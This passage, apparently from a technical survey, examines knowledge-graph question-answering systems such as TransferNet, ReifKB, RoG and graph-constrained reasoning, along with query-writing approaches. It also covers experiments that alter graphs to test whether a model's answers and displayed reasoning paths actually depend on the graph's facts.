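Cohen, Sun and colleagues (2020) had already used the same multiplication in their ReifKB system, described in *Scalable Neural Methods for Reasoning With a Symbolic Knowledge Base*. They proved that an entity has a positive score after a step exactly when an edge connects it to an entity that already had one, through a relation with positive weight. This holds because scores and weights are never negative, so contributions cannot cancel out, and a missing edge contributes nothing. The proof also covers TransferNet's multiplication step when the relations are labelled. However, a softmax gives every relation at least a tiny probability, so some score flows along every edge that leaves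 the current entities.

ReifKB processes questions much more crudely than TransferNet. It averages the vectors of all the words and applies a different linear layer to that average at each hop. TransferNet's main addition is to weight the words differently at each hop.

Cohen's group also tested how much it helps to carry a whole set of entities forward, using artificial questions about ten moves on a grid to compare ReifKB with MINERVA, the walking agent of Das and colleagues. When every move had one possible destination, MINERVA answered 99.3% correctly and ReifKB 98.9%. When the group added moves with two possible destinations, such as "vertical" for north or south, MINERVA fell to 34.4% and ReifKB only to 73.6%. This is good evidence for carrying sets forward, since little else changed between the two conditions.

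The approach also works on large graphs. Cohen's group ran ReifKB on 43.7 million Freebase facts about 12.9 million entities by storing the graph as three sparse matrices that list the head, relation and tail of each triple. One training pass over WebQSP took less than ten minutes on four processors.

### The results of 2021

The table gives the Hits@1 scores that Shi and colleagues report. PullNet, an earlier system, retrieves a subgraph in stages and reasons over it with a graph neural network.

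| System | MetaQA, 1 hop | 2 hops | 3 hops | WebQSP | CWQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key-value memory network | 95.8% | 25.1% | 10.1% | 46.7% | 21.1% |
| ReifKB | 96.2% | 81.1% | 72.3% | 52.7% | – |
| SRN | 97.0% | 95.1% | 75.2% | – | – |
| PullNet | 97.0% | 99.9% | 91.4% | 68.1% | 47.2% |
| TransferNet | 97.5% | 100% | 100% | 71.4% | 48.6% |

TransferNet did worst on MetaQA's easiest questions because some films share a title. "Who acted in The Last of the Mohicans" could refer to a film from 1920 or one from 1936. TransferNet returns the actors of both, but the dataset lists only the 1920 cast as correct. In longer questions, the other relations mostly rule out the wrong film.

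Shi's group call the labelled version of MetaQA nearly solved. That is fair, but the dataset has only nine relations, so it is a narrow test. On WebQSP, NSM scored 74.3% in the same year with help from its teacher network. Both systems now score far lower than newer ones. *TRACE* (2026) reports 90.3% on WebQSP and 75.7% on CWQ for a system that uses the language model GPT-4.1-mini.

The CWQ score comes from the development set. Much of the shortfall has little to do with how TransferNet moves scores, because Shi's group ran it on subgraphs of about 1,950 entities that contained only 64% of the answers. Two hops are also too few for some CWQ questions. TransferNet has no suitable operation for conjunctions, because it adds scores from different routes instead of requiring an entity to lie on both. Cohen and colleagues note that multiplying two score vectors entry by entry would find the intersection.

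ReifKB's results on MetaQA also show that a relation path doesn't always determine the answer. For "other movies with the same director as Pulp Fiction", the path goes from the film to its director, then to all of that director's films, including *Pulp Fiction*. Cohen's group added a rule that removes the topic entity from the answers, which raised accuracy from 81.1% to 95.4% on two-hop questions and from 72.3% to 79.7% on three-hop questions. Shi's group describe no such rule. But their equations would give *Pulp Fiction* about the same score as the director's other films, so a version that scored 100% probably had some way to exclude it.

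### One score, many paths

Writing out the multiplications shows what a score consists of. If $x$ is the topic entity and $j$ is any other entity, then

$$a^t_j = \sum_{x \to e_1 \to \cdots \to j}\; \prod_{k=1}^{t} p^k_{r_k}$$

where the sum covers every chain of $t$ edges from $x$ to $j$, and $r_k$ is the relation on the chain's $k$-th edge. (TransferNet also reduces any score above 1 to exactly 1 after each hop. Without this cap, average accuracy on labelled MetaQA falls from 99.4% to 94.7%.)

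Take the graph that includes Michelle Obama, and suppose TransferNet is less sure of itself. It gives Children 0.6 and Spouse 0.4 at the first hop, Age 0.6 and Children 0.4 at the second, and Age 1 at the third. The direct path through Malia gives 18 a score of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 after two hops. The detour through Michelle and then Malia gives it 0.4 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.16 after three. If the hop probabilities are 0.6 for two hops and 0.4 for three, the final score is

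$$0.6 \times 0.36 + 0.4 \times 0.16 = 0.28$$

About 77% of this comes from the direct path and 23% from the detour. Printing "Children, Age" would show only the direct path. Unlike NSM, TransferNet lets a developer calculate these shares exactly, as long as no score has reached the cap. On a graph like Freebase, however, the full list of contributing paths could be very long.

Because TransferNet adds up path scores, the number of paths also matters. Ten paths worth 0.09 each outscore a single path worth 0.8, even if each of the ten is a poor match for the question. Wang, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful Rule Extraction for Differentiable Rule Learning Models*, studied this effect in DRUM, a system that predicts missing triples by the same kind of repeated multiplication. In one example, DRUM predicts that Alice has flu only if she has been in contact with at least two flu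 patients. An ordinary if-then rule can't express this condition because it applies as soon as there is one match. They proved that for some DRUM models, no set of such rules gives the same predictions on every graph. The theorem doesn't apply directly to TransferNet, which ranks entities instead of applying a threshold, but TransferNet's scores depend on the number of paths in the same way.

Another problem arises when a model splits its weight between two relation paths. *DRUM* (2019) describes it in NeuralLP, an earlier rule learner introduced in *Differentiable Learning of Logical Rules for Knowledge Base Reasoning* (2017). NeuralLP's second most confident rule has to share a relation with its most confident one, so a wrong rule can get high confidence by resembling the right one. One such rule concludes that a person's brother is also that person's son. TransferNet chooses the relations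 for each hop from the question alone, so the weights for one hop don't depend on which relation was followed before it. If it gives some weight to Children → Age and some to Spouse → Profession, it also gives weight to Children → Profession and Spouse → Age.

### Sentences as relations, and the language mask

Shi's group also ran TransferNet on a graph made from text. Whenever a sentence in an article about a film mentions another entity, that sentence, with placeholders for the two names, becomes the relation between the film and the entity. Such a graph is easy to build and can contain facts that a hand-made graph lacks. TransferNet scores each relation by comparing its sentence with the query vector. From text alone, it answered 95.5%, 98.1% and 94.3% of MetaQA's one-, two- and three-hop questions, while PullNet scored 78.2% on the three-hop questions.

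Sentences are vaguer than labels. In one of the paper's examples, "was published in" leads from *Harry Potter* to both the United Kingdom and 1997, so both get the same score, whether the question asks where or when. TransferNet therefore calculates a language mask, a number $m_i$ between 0 and 1 for every entity, and multiplies it by the entity's final score:

$$m = \mathrm{sigmoid}(\mathrm{MLP}(q)), \qquad \hat a^*_i = m_i\, a^*_i$$

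Here $q$ represents the whole question and MLP is a learned layer. The mask does not depend on the graph or the hops. Because it only multiplies the scores, it can't add an entity that they never reached, but it can change which reached entity ranks first.

Without the mask, average accuracy on the text graph falls from 95.8% to 62.1%. So for roughly a third of the questions, following the sentences leads to both the right answer and at least one wrong entity that scores as high or higher. The displayed relations do not explain how TransferNet selects between them.

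The mask may only select the type of answer, such as a year for a "when" question, which would be harmless and easy to explain to a user. But it has a separate output for every entity, so it could also learn that some years or actors are common answers to certain questions. Comparing the mask's values for entities of the same type would test this. If all years get nearly the same value for a question about a date, the mask selects only the type, and the path has to determine the year. Shi and colleagues report no such comparison.

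### The evidence for transparency

Shi and colleagues call TransferNet "highly-transparent". When relations are labelled, the design partly supports this, because the model computes its answer from the relation probabilities, entity scores and hop probabilities.

The paper's evidence that people can read these quantities is two worked examples, both three-hop questions. In the first, on the labelled graph, TransferNet goes from a film to its director, then to the director's films, and then to their actors. In the second, on the text graph, it goes from a film to the novelist Harold Bell Wright, then to another film based on his work, and then to both "Western" and "1926". The question asks for the release year, and the mask removes "Western". The figure shows the mask, so a reader can see that something other than the path removed the genre, but not why.

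Two examples can't show how often the steps are right. He et al. measured NSM's intermediate entities against MetaQA's reference paths in the same year, and TransferNet's steps could have been checked in a similar way. Its perfect scores are some indirect evidence that the steps are right. If TransferNet had regularly confused directors with writers, it would have failed on films where they are different people, and it made no errors on 29,146 multi-hop test questions. This argument is much weaker for WebQSP, where the graph has 572 relations and more than a quarter of the answers are wrong.

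The display can also mislead in smaller ways. It highlights entities that score above 0.8, but an entity can reach that score through many lower-scoring predecessors, which the display doesn't highlight. TransferNet calculates second and third hops even for a one-hop question, although the hop probabilities may give them almost no weight. The highlighted words are also less informative than they look, because the vector for "daughter", for example, already contains information about the words around it.

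### Writing a query instead

The older approach of translating the question into a formal query makes the answer depend entirely on the displayed steps. Lan and colleagues divide it into four stages. The system analyses the question, drafts a query without specific entities or relations, fills these in from the graph, and runs the result. For the Obama question, the finished query might look like this in a simplified form of SPARQL:

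```
SELECT ?age WHERE {
  Barack_Obama  Children  ?daughter .
  ?daughter     Age       ?age .
}
```

A database returns 18 and 14 solely by running this query. Small probabilities don't contribute to the result, and the number of paths to an entity doesn't affect whether it is an answer. A query can also express things that a chain of relations can't. For example, adding a line that sorts the results by age and keeps the first would answer "How old is Obama's younger daughter?" and make the comparison visible in the query.

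However, the query returns nothing if an edge it needs is missing, such as the Age edges for the daughters. TransferNet can't cross a missing edge either, but it always returns the highest-scoring entity. Without the Age edges in the worked example, only the daughters would have positive scores, at 0.045 each, so TransferNet would answer "How old is Obama's daughter?" with a name. An empty result is more useful because it shows that the graph or the query is at fault.

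Missing facts are common in the graphs researchers use for testing. *Less but Sufficient* (2026) reports running the reference query for each of CWQ's 3,531 test questions on a cut-down graph that an earlier project had prepared for that question. For 787 questions (22%), the query returned nothing. For 683 questions, no accepted answer was reachable in the graph, so TransferNet could not have answered those either.

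*GenSPARQL* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fills such gaps by letting a query call a language model. Its test graph of the 2026 World Cup doesn't include the players' positions, so an ordinary query for the positions of Argentina's players returns nothing. A GenSPARQL query first finds the 26 Argentine players in the graph and then gets each one's position from a language model. When three fairly small models named a position for a player, they were right 55% to 59% of the time, compared with 33% for always answering "midfielder". One of the three gave no answer for a quarter of the players. The query shows which part of the answer came from a model, but no triple in the graph supports that part.

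### Query-writing systems in 2025 and 2026

Language models have made queries much easier to write, but a single mistake can still stop one from running. *KBQA-R1* (2025) gives the examples of a mistyped relation name and an unmatched parenthesis. Its system builds the query from six kinds of action, such as following a relation, intersecting two sets, or counting. After each action, it runs the query so far and shows the result to the language model. It also compares any relation the model proposes with those attached to the current entity, and uses the closest match if the two are similar enough.

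This makes each step checkable, but the final answer may not match the query results, because the language model writes it after receiving them and is not required to copy them. Comparing each written answer with the output of the last query would show how often they differ.

*GAPD* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) improved the training of this kind of system. Its model reached an F1 of 86.1% on WebQSP and 89.5% on GrailQA, another Freebase dataset, which tests unfamiliar relations and combinations of relations. KBQA-R1 scored 83.4% and 86.1%. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, using the same actions without special training, scored 76.7% and 76.3%. These scores are for systems that already know which entities the question mentions. They aren't comparable with TransferNet's Hits@1, since F1 also penalises missing and extra answers.

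Performance varies more on other graphs. At the TEXT2SPARQL challenge in May 2026, entrants wrote queries for 50 questions about DBpedia, a public graph drawn from Wikipedia, and 50 about an undocumented company graph, each in two languages. *SPARQL-LLM in the TEXT2SPARQL 2026 Challenge* (Smeros, Emonet and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning system, which scored an F1 of 72% to 78% on DBpedia and 81% to 85% on the company graph. The runner-up scored 49% to 64%, and several other entries stayed below 40% on every test.

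A query can also run without errors but misrepresent the question. Since no error message flags these mistakes, the method in *GGC* (2026) tries to detect when a generated query needs correcting. Training doesn't always discourage them. Sun and colleagues guide their model towards the next step of the reference query, but they drop this guidance whenever the model's own step reaches the same entities. This allows legitimate alternative routes, but it also means that a query can contain a spurious relation and still return the right answer. For example, if a film's director also wrote it, "written by" and "directed by" lead to the same person, so a model that picks the wrong relation gets no correction on that question, though it may still be penalised for the habit on other questions.

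## Changing the graph to test whether answers depend on it

A query's answer can only come from the graph, but many newer systems include a language model that might also produce the answer from its training. One way to find out where an answer came from is the erasure test, which changes facts in the displayed path and checks whether the answer changes. A full test also changes unrelated facts, which should not affect the answer.

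### One question, two changes

Suppose a system answers "How old is Obama's daughter?" with 18 and displays the path Barack Obama –Children→ Malia Obama –Age→ 18. We first change Malia's age in the graph to 25. We then restore her age and change an unrelated fact, Michelle Obama's profession.

| System | Answer after changing Malia's age to 25 | Answer after changing Michelle's profession |
|---|---|---|
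| Follows the displayed path | 25 | 18 |
| Remembers the answer from training | 18 | 18 |
| Breaks down when anything changes | unpredictable | unpredictable |

Both changes are necessary. Without the second, a system that breaks down easily could look like one that uses the path.

Replacing a fact is more informative than deleting it. If we deleted Malia's age, a system that works properly could answer 14, Sasha's age, but so could a system that was guessing. If we replaced Malia's age instead, a system that works properly should give one particular new answer. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) applies this stricter standard, called flip-to-target, to the written reasoning of language models.

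Zhou and colleagues also intervened in IRN by substituting true relations, but they changed the network's intermediate predictions rather than the graph.

### Altering every edge: Raman and colleagues

Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, tested models that combine a graph with a text encoder. Their question-answering models, RN and MHGRN, choose among several answers to a commonsense question. For a question $x$ and a candidate answer $y$, the score is

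$$S(x,y) = \mathrm{MLP}\big([h_{\text{text}};\, h_{\text{graph}}]\big)$$

The language model BERT encodes the question and the candidate answer as $h_{\text{text}}$. The graph module produces $h_{\text{graph}}$ from facts in ConceptNet, a graph of everyday knowledge. It uses attention to weight the paths between the entities mentioned. Researchers had presented the paths with the most attention as explanations.

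Raman's group trained each model on the original graph, froze it, altered the graph and tested the model again. They had four simple ways of altering edges such as (Child, AtLocation, Classroom):

- *Relation swapping* exchanges the relations of two random edges.
- *Relation replacement* gives an edge the relation that a separate scoring model considers least likely.
- *Edge rewiring* connects the head to an entity that was not its neighbour.
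- *Edge deletion* removes edges until only ten remain in the whole graph.

They also trained a reinforcement learning policy to replace relations. The policy could choose only among the least plausible relations and was rewarded for keeping the model's answers accurate.

They measured how far an altered graph departed from the original by averaging the scoring model's plausibility ratings over all its edges. The original graph, ConceptNet, scored 0.94 on the CommonsenseQA dataset. Relation swapping lowered this to 0.83, rewiring to 0.51, replacement to 0.33 and the learned policy to about 0.32. Deletion lowered it only to 0.93, because the ten surviving edges were still true.

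Two other measures compare the graphs' structure, one by how many edges each entity has and the other by how tightly each entity's neighbours connect to each other. Both scores were low for every alteration, but the edge-count score is hard to trust. Swapping relations moves no edges, so the published formula should give 1, the score for identical graphs, but the paper reports 0.006.

The table shows accuracy on CommonsenseQA (CSQA) and OpenBookQA (OBQA), a set of science questions.

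| Graph | RN, CSQA | MHGRN, CSQA | RN, OBQA | MHGRN, OBQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (text only) | 53.4% | 53.4% | 62.0% | 62.0% |
| Original | 56.9% | 57.2% | 66.8% | 68.0% |
| Relations swapped | 53.4% | 53.4% | 67.0% | 67.3% |
| Relations replaced | 53.4% | 52.2% | 66.8% | 67.6% |
| Edges rewired | 53.4% | 52.2% | 66.6% | 67.0% |
| Edges deleted | 52.2% | 51.0% | 66.8% | 67.6% |
| Learned policy | 55.2% | 55.5% | 67.3% | 67.7% |

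The two datasets lead to different conclusions. On CSQA, every simple alteration removed the three or four points that the graph had added, so the models needed something in the original graph. The learned policy kept about half of the gain, but it was searching for a graph that would preserve accuracy. Its success therefore shows that such nonsensical graphs exist, but doesn't show that nonsensical graphs are usually harmless.

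The OBQA result is more damaging for the models because accuracy fell by at most 0.4 points even with ten edges left. The facts in the graph therefore can't explain why these models beat the text-only one. When Raman's group replaced $h_{\text{graph}}$ with zeros, the models kept more than half of their advantage.

*GNN is a Counter?* (2021) offers a partial explanation. On both datasets, a very simple module that counts graph features outperformed the existing graph modules. A model that mostly counts could perform well even with wrong relations, but this doesn't explain why deleting nearly all the edges did so little harm on OBQA.

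Accuracy can also stay the same when answers change, since a model may correct some of its wrong answers while getting as many other questions newly wrong. The share of answers that changed would better measure dependence on the graph, but the paper reports only accuracy.

Raman's group ran the same tests on two recommendation systems, KGCN and RippleNet, using music and film data. They measured AUC, the chance that a system ranks an item the user chose above one the user did not. Replacing every relation lowered AUC by at most 0.12 points, whereas deleting the edges lowered it by 5 to 10 points, so the systems depended on the edges but hardly on which relations they represented.

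### What people thought of the explanations

For 30 questions that MHGRN had answered correctly, three people rated the path with the most attention for each candidate answer. They scored each path from 0 to 1 on readability (whether it made sense) and usability (whether it was relevant to the question and answer).

| Graph | Readability, CSQA | Usability, CSQA | Readability, OBQA | Usability, OBQA |
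|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| Learned policy | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

In one example, the original graph gave "print –Antonym→ handwritten", a sensible reason for choosing handwritten cards over printed ones, while the altered graph gave the nonsensical "print –NotDesires→ handwritten".

The ratings are low even for the original graph, but they are weak evidence. The raters agreed only slightly (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.19, where 1 is perfect agreement), and most of the paths led to wrong candidates, which may be one reason so few seemed relevant. And because the ratings measure plausibility, they can't show which paths the model used.

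### How far the result carries over

RN and MHGRN can answer more than half of these questions from text alone, so the graph could affect only a small share of their answers. Raman's result shows that attention to a fact is poor evidence that the answer depends on that fact, even in a model that a graph makes more accurate. It doesn't show that MINERVA and TransferNet work without using their graphs, because they can't answer from text alone. Without any edges, MINERVA could not leave the topic entity, and TransferNet's scores would all be zero after one hop.

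In *MissDiag*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested 13 systems, including some closer to those in the earlier sections. They removed up to 30% of the edges from the small graph supplied with each of 1,050 questions, and did not retrain the systems. Removing edges at or near the answer lowered F1 for every system, by 10.3 to 21.3 points. NSM lost 12.1 points, so its answers depend on that part of the graph.

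Removing edges that touch the topic entity but not the answer raised NSM's F1 by 24.1 points, from 46.7 to about 71. Perhaps these edges mostly led NSM to wrong answers. But in a multi-hop question, the removed edges can include the first step of the reference path. NSM can give probability to an entity that no highlighted entity leads to, so it may still have found some answers without that step. Checking whether the removed edges were on the reference path would separate these explanations.

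### Language models with the wrong graph

Experiments on language models have to distinguish between what a model takes from the graph and what it learned in training. In *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, Canedo (2026) made both kinds of change from the Obama example. Six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google answered 125 questions about Wikidata, usually with 50 triples in the prompt. On average, 23 of these triples were on the reference query's path, and the rest were about nearby entities.

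The scores below are F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and measure the overlap between the words in an answer and those in the correct one. One prompt instructed the models to use only the supplied facts, and the other also allowed them to use their own knowledge.

| Triples in the prompt | Supplied facts only | Own knowledge allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Reference path and nearby facts | 0.579 | 0.627 |
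| Reference path and unrelated facts | 0.583 | – |
| Another question's triples | 0.005 | 0.231 |
| None | 0.035 | – |

Replacing the facts around the path made no measurable difference, though only four of the models were tested this way. Replacing everything, including the path, sharply reduced accuracy. When the models were allowed to use their own knowledge, they still scored 0.551 on questions they could already answer without a graph, compared with 0.006 on the others. Almost all the answers that were still correct with the wrong graph therefore came from the models' own knowledge.

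This is good evidence that the models needed the path when they didn't know the answer. But Canedo replaced the whole path at once, so the experiment can't show whether each step mattered. In the prompt that allowed only the supplied facts, Canedo also asked the model to cite the triples it had used. As unrelated facts replaced nearby ones, the share of cited triples that matched the supplied graph fell from 91.4% to 88.8% while the answers stayed as accurate, so measuring accuracy alone can miss a decline in the cited evidence.

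The instruction has to stay the same when the graph changes. Without any triples, the models scored 0.299 when told to answer from their own knowledge and 0.035 when told to use only the supplied facts. Canedo at first compared models that had a graph and were told to use only its facts with models that had no graph and were told to answer from their own knowledge. Canedo found that graphs hurt answers to longer questions, but later retracted this finding.

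*GRACE* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) changed individual facts, which is closer to the Obama example. It used five versions of the graph for each of 4,028 questions. The answer options always included the real answer, a false answer and "insufficient information". The table shows how often the language model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B chose the option that each version supports, and illustrates the versions with the question "What currency is used by the country whose capital is Paris?"

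| Change to the graph | Supported option | Chosen |
|---|---|---|
| None | euro | 60.9% |
| A necessary edge removed | insufficient information | 54.6% |
| Similar entities added, such as the franc as a former currency | euro | 59.3% |
| Well-connected entities added, such as the EU | euro | 59.9% |
| Euro replaced with French franc | French franc | 42.4% |

Additions to the graph that should not matter lowered accuracy by less than two points. Replacing the answer had a much larger effect, but the model often did not follow the edit. It chose the option the graph supported for 60.9% of questions on the intact graph and 42.4% after the replacement. So for at least 18.5% of questions, or about 30% of those it had answered correctly on the intact graph, it did not switch to the new answer. The model probably answered some of these from memory, but it may also have noticed the conflict and chosen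 "insufficient information".

The result for removed edges is less reliable because about 99% of those graphs contain the words "Unknown entity", which could reveal that something is missing.

Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, ran a similar test with open answers. They took questions that a model answers correctly without a graph and supplied a graph with a false answer. Qwen then gave the right answer for only 8.2% of these graphs and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B for 12.0%, so the models seldom kept their original answers. But Llama usually didn't adopt the false answer either. It gave a wrong answer in about 20% of cases and declined to answer in the remaining 68%.

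Models can also apply an edit in the wrong place. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) changed single edges and asked two-hop questions. Models sometimes ignored the change, and sometimes relied on it too heavily and failed to use other knowledge the question needed.

Renaming the entities also keeps a model from relying on memory. *SynthWorlds* (2025) builds two matching worlds, one with real names and one with invented names, so the difference in scores measures how much real-world knowledge helps. In *KG-LLM-Bench* (2025), renaming made little difference, probably because its questions were about small samples of a graph. Knowing how many countries border France doesn't help if the sample includes only some of the borders.

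### Objections and controls

An altered graph may be unlike anything a model saw in training, so the unfamiliar input itself could cause a wrong answer. In *Graph Evidence Is Not Enough* (2026), a language model received graph information as special input tokens. On questions about DBLP, a database of computer science publications, it scored 34.0% with the normal tokens, 15.0% with none and 6.0% with the tokens shuffled. Because the model did worse with shuffled tokens than with none, lost information can't explain the whole drop from 34.0%.

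The control makes changes of the same kind and size to unrelated facts. Replacements should also look normal, so Malia's age should be replaced with another age, not a city. Flip-to-target also helps, because a model merely disrupted by the edit is unlikely to answer 25.

An answer can also survive because the graph contains a second valid path to it. If Michelle Obama is in the graph, deleting the edge from Barack to Malia still leaves a route to 18 through Michelle. *Explore-over-Graph* (2026) describes a system that looks for evidence elsewhere in the graph when triples are missing. In tests by Wang and colleagues, removing edges near the answer lowered language models' scores by 26.7 points on the smallest graphs but only 7.4 on the largest, which probably had more alternative routes.

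One can control for this by finding all the routes to the answer and removing them all at once, or by changing a fact that they share. Both routes to 18 use Malia's age, so changing her age to 25 affects both.

The hardest case is a system that uses the graph but not the path it displays. Suppose a language model already associates the name Malia with Obama's daughter and finds 18 by looking for an age next to that name. Changing her age to 25 changes the answer, as it should, but the model never used the Children edge it displays. On questions about PubMed, a database of medical papers, the model in *Graph Evidence Is Not Enough* needed the graph's content but hardly used its arrangement. It scored 52.0% with normal tokens, 51.3% with shuffled ones and 19.5% with none.

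Testing each displayed edge separately can reveal this. We could leave both daughters' ages unchanged, remove their Children edges from Barack, and give him an invented daughter aged 30. A system that follows Children and then Age should answer 30, while one that looks up Malia's age will still answer 18.

The experiments by the groups of Raman, Wang, Canedo and Pham don't settle this, because the researchers took the edges they changed from the graph or the reference path, not from the path a system displayed. *KGRAG-Ex* (2025) comes closer by altering parts of the paths retrieved for a language model and using the effects on the output to explain which parts mattered.

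## Language models that write relation paths: RoG and graph-constrained decoding

In most of those experiments, researchers selected the triples that the language model received. In *Reasoning on Graphs*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2023) instead had the model write relation paths for each question. Their system, RoG, then searches the graph for facts that match those paths and answers from what it finds. Its successor, graph-constrained reasoning (GCR), prevents the model from writing a path that isn't in the graph. But a path in the graph can still be the wrong one for the question, and the model that gives the final answer can answer without using it.

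### Plan, search, answer

To answer "How old is Obama's daughter?", RoG first uses a fine-tuned LLaMA2-Chat-7B language model to write relation paths, which Luo and colleagues call plans. It keeps the three most probable plans, which here might be Children → Age, Children → Date of Birth and Spouse → Age.

An ordinary search program starts at Barack Obama and follows each plan, collecting every chain of triples that matches. The plan Children → Age yields two chains, one through Malia to 18 and one through Sasha to 14. A plan that uses a relation missing from the graph yields no chains. The same language model then takes the question and all the chains as text and generates the answer.

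In symbols, with $z$ for a plan, $q$ for the question, $G$ for the graph and $a$ for the answer, RoG is designed around

$$P(a \mid q, G) = \sum_z P(z \mid q)\, P(a \mid q, z, G)$$

The first factor is the planner and the second is the answering step. In practice, the answering step reads the chains from all three plans together, so nobody can calculate how much one plan contributed. TransferNet does allow this calculation for a path.

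The search is edge-by-edge reasoning in the strict sense, and it follows a one-to-many relation to every entity. But the language model, not the search, produces the answer. It is prompted to answer "based on the reasoning paths" but isn't forbidden to use other knowledge.

### Why shortest paths make doubtful targets

WebQSP and CWQ both come with annotated queries, but RoG learns to plan from questions and answers. For each training question, Luo and colleagues find the shortest paths in the graph from the topic entity to the answer and treat all of them as correct. If $Z^*$ is the set of these paths, the planning loss is

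$$L_{\text{plan}} = -\frac{1}{|Z^*|} \sum_{z \in Z^*} \ln P(z \mid q)$$

Keeping only the shortest paths is a reasonable first filter, but it ignores the question's wording. In the graph with Michelle Obama, the shortest path from Barack to 18 is Children → Age, so the rule discards the longer path through his wife. It does the same for "How old is the daughter of Obama's wife?", where the reference path is Spouse → Children → Age. Training on that example would teach the model to omit the Spouse relation even when the question mentions it.

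*Reward on Path* gives an example from CWQ: "What language would be spoken in the region where the Khorshid newspaper is circulated?" The right path goes from the newspaper to its circulation area and then to the languages spoken there. A one-hop path to the newspaper's own language reaches the same answer, so a shortest-path rule would keep this shortcut and discard the right path.

Ties cause a different problem. Suppose a question asks who directed a film, and the director also wrote it. "Directed by" and "written by" are equally short paths, so both become targets. A planner that gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 1.20, compared with 0.69 for one that gives each 0.5. Training on this question therefore weakens the planner's preference for the right relation. Films with a separate writer and director counteract this, so the harm depends on how often the two relations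 coincide in the training data. RoG's 30,465 training questions produced 216,006 planning examples, about seven per question, though questions with several answers probably account for some of these.

Some of RoG's plans substitute a similar relation for the correct one. For "where did edgar allan poe died?", its first plan uses the place of death, but its third uses the place of birth. For a question about the songs Justin Bieber wrote, the first plan uses the relation between a recording and its artist, and the second and third use the relations for compositions. Yih's group saw the same mistake in 2016 in a system trained only on answers.

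### How much RoG's answers depend on its paths

RoG's Hits@1 was 85.7% on WebQSP and 62.6% on CWQ, well above TransferNet's 71.4% and 48.6%. But much of RoG's accuracy comes from its language model, which scored 73.9% and 53.5% when fine-tuned on the questions but given no paths. The model without paths must therefore have correctly answered at least 69% of the WebQSP questions that RoG got right. So a correct answer with a sensible path is only weak evidence that the path was needed.

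Luo and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of RoG. The table gives the resulting F1 scores.

| Version | WebQSP | CWQ |
|---|---|---|
| Full RoG | 70.8% | 56.2% |
| No paths | 49.7% | 33.8% |
| Random paths from the graph | 35.2% | 37.6% |
| All entities that the plans reach, with no answering step | 49.6% | 22.3% |

They conclude that random paths are worse than none, but the figures support this only for WebQSP. There, random paths lowered F1 by more than 14 points, so the paths do affect the answering step, even if for the worse. In an experiment by Zhao's group, which Canedo cites, adding false triples chosen to mislead RoG also cut its F1, from 70% to 38%. RoG's paths helped models that had not trained with them. Flan-T5-xl, a weak model on this task, went from 31.0% to 67.9% on WebQSP when it received them. These results are good evidence that the paths influence many answers,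 though they can't show which ones.

The last row of the table shows how much the paths leave undecided. On CWQ, the plans reach 67.9% of the right answers, but only 18.9% of the entities they reach are right. The answering step has to choose among these entities, and the path doesn't show how it does so. For example, one question asks for the home stadium of the team that won the 1946 World Series. The plan leads to the St. Louis Cardinals and then, along a single relation, to both Busch Stadium and Roger Dean Stadium. RoG correctly answers Busch Stadium and cites the path that leads there, but an equally good path leads to Roger Dean Stadium.

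### Explanations written with the answer in hand

RoG can also explain its answers in English. Luo and colleagues gave ChatGPT 2,000 questions with their paths and correct answers, had it write explanations justifying those answers, and trained RoG on the explanations.

Some of RoG's explanations don't support their conclusions. When asked for the time zone in Louisiana, RoG correctly answers Central Time, but its explanation places Louisiana inside Alexandria, which is a city in Louisiana, and then states that the United States is in the Central Time Zone. The country has several time zones, so the answer doesn't follow.

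Another question is which child of Walt Disney died from lung cancer. RoG correctly answers Sharon Mae Disney, but its explanation is that she and Walt Disney both died of it, which doesn't show that she was his child. The retrieved chains do contain the parent-child link, but it is easy to misread. Arrows labeled "parents" lead from Walt Disney to his father, his mother and Sharon. The search apparently followed the edge from Sharon to her father backwards, but the printed arrow doesn't show this, so someone checking the chain would find a real edge that seems to make Sharon her father's parent.

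### A prefix tree of permitted paths

RoG's planner can also write invalid steps. Sui, He and colleagues (2024), in *FiDeLiS*, found that 33% of RoG's generated steps had formatting errors or referred to facts that weren't in the graph. An invalid plan mostly wastes one of RoG's three attempts, because the search finds nothing to match it. The danger is greater when a model writes entities as well as relations, because an invented fact then appears directly in the displayed path.

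Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-constrained Reasoning*, designed GCR to rule this out. A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. GCR interferes at this point. Before the model starts, a program collects all the paths up to a certain length that leave the topic entity. It writes them as strings of tokens and merges strings with the same beginning into a prefix tree. Treating each name as a single token, a small tree for the Obama question looks like this:

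```
Barack Obama
├── Children
│   ├── Malia Obama ── Age ── 18
│   └── Sasha Obama ── Age ── 14
└── Spouse
    └── Michelle Obama
```

Suppose the model has written "Barack Obama" and gives Daughter a probability of 0.6, Children 0.3 and Spouse 0.1. Left alone, it would most likely write Daughter, a relation that the graph doesn't have. The tree has no branch with that name, so GCR sets its probability to zero, and Children becomes the best remaining choice. For a path $w$ with tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$, the rule is

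$$P(w \mid q) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(w_i \mid q, w_1 \dots w_{i-1})\; C(w_1 \dots w_i)$$

where $C$ is 1 if the tokens so far begin some path in the tree and 0 if they don't. A single zero makes the whole product zero.

Because $C$ depends on everything written so far, GCR also keeps the steps connected. After Barack Obama → Children → Malia Obama → Age, the model can write 18 but not 14, although 14 appears elsewhere in the tree. In practice, the tree also branches inside names, because a name can span several tokens. In the example from Luo, Zhao and colleagues' conference slides, "Barack" and "Obama" are separate tokens.

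The model that writes these paths is fine-tuned for the task, again with shortest paths as its targets. Once a path is complete, the model writes a candidate answer without the constraint. GCR produces ten paths and passes them to a second, general-purpose model, such as ChatGPT or GPT-4o-mini, which gives the final answer, also without constraint.

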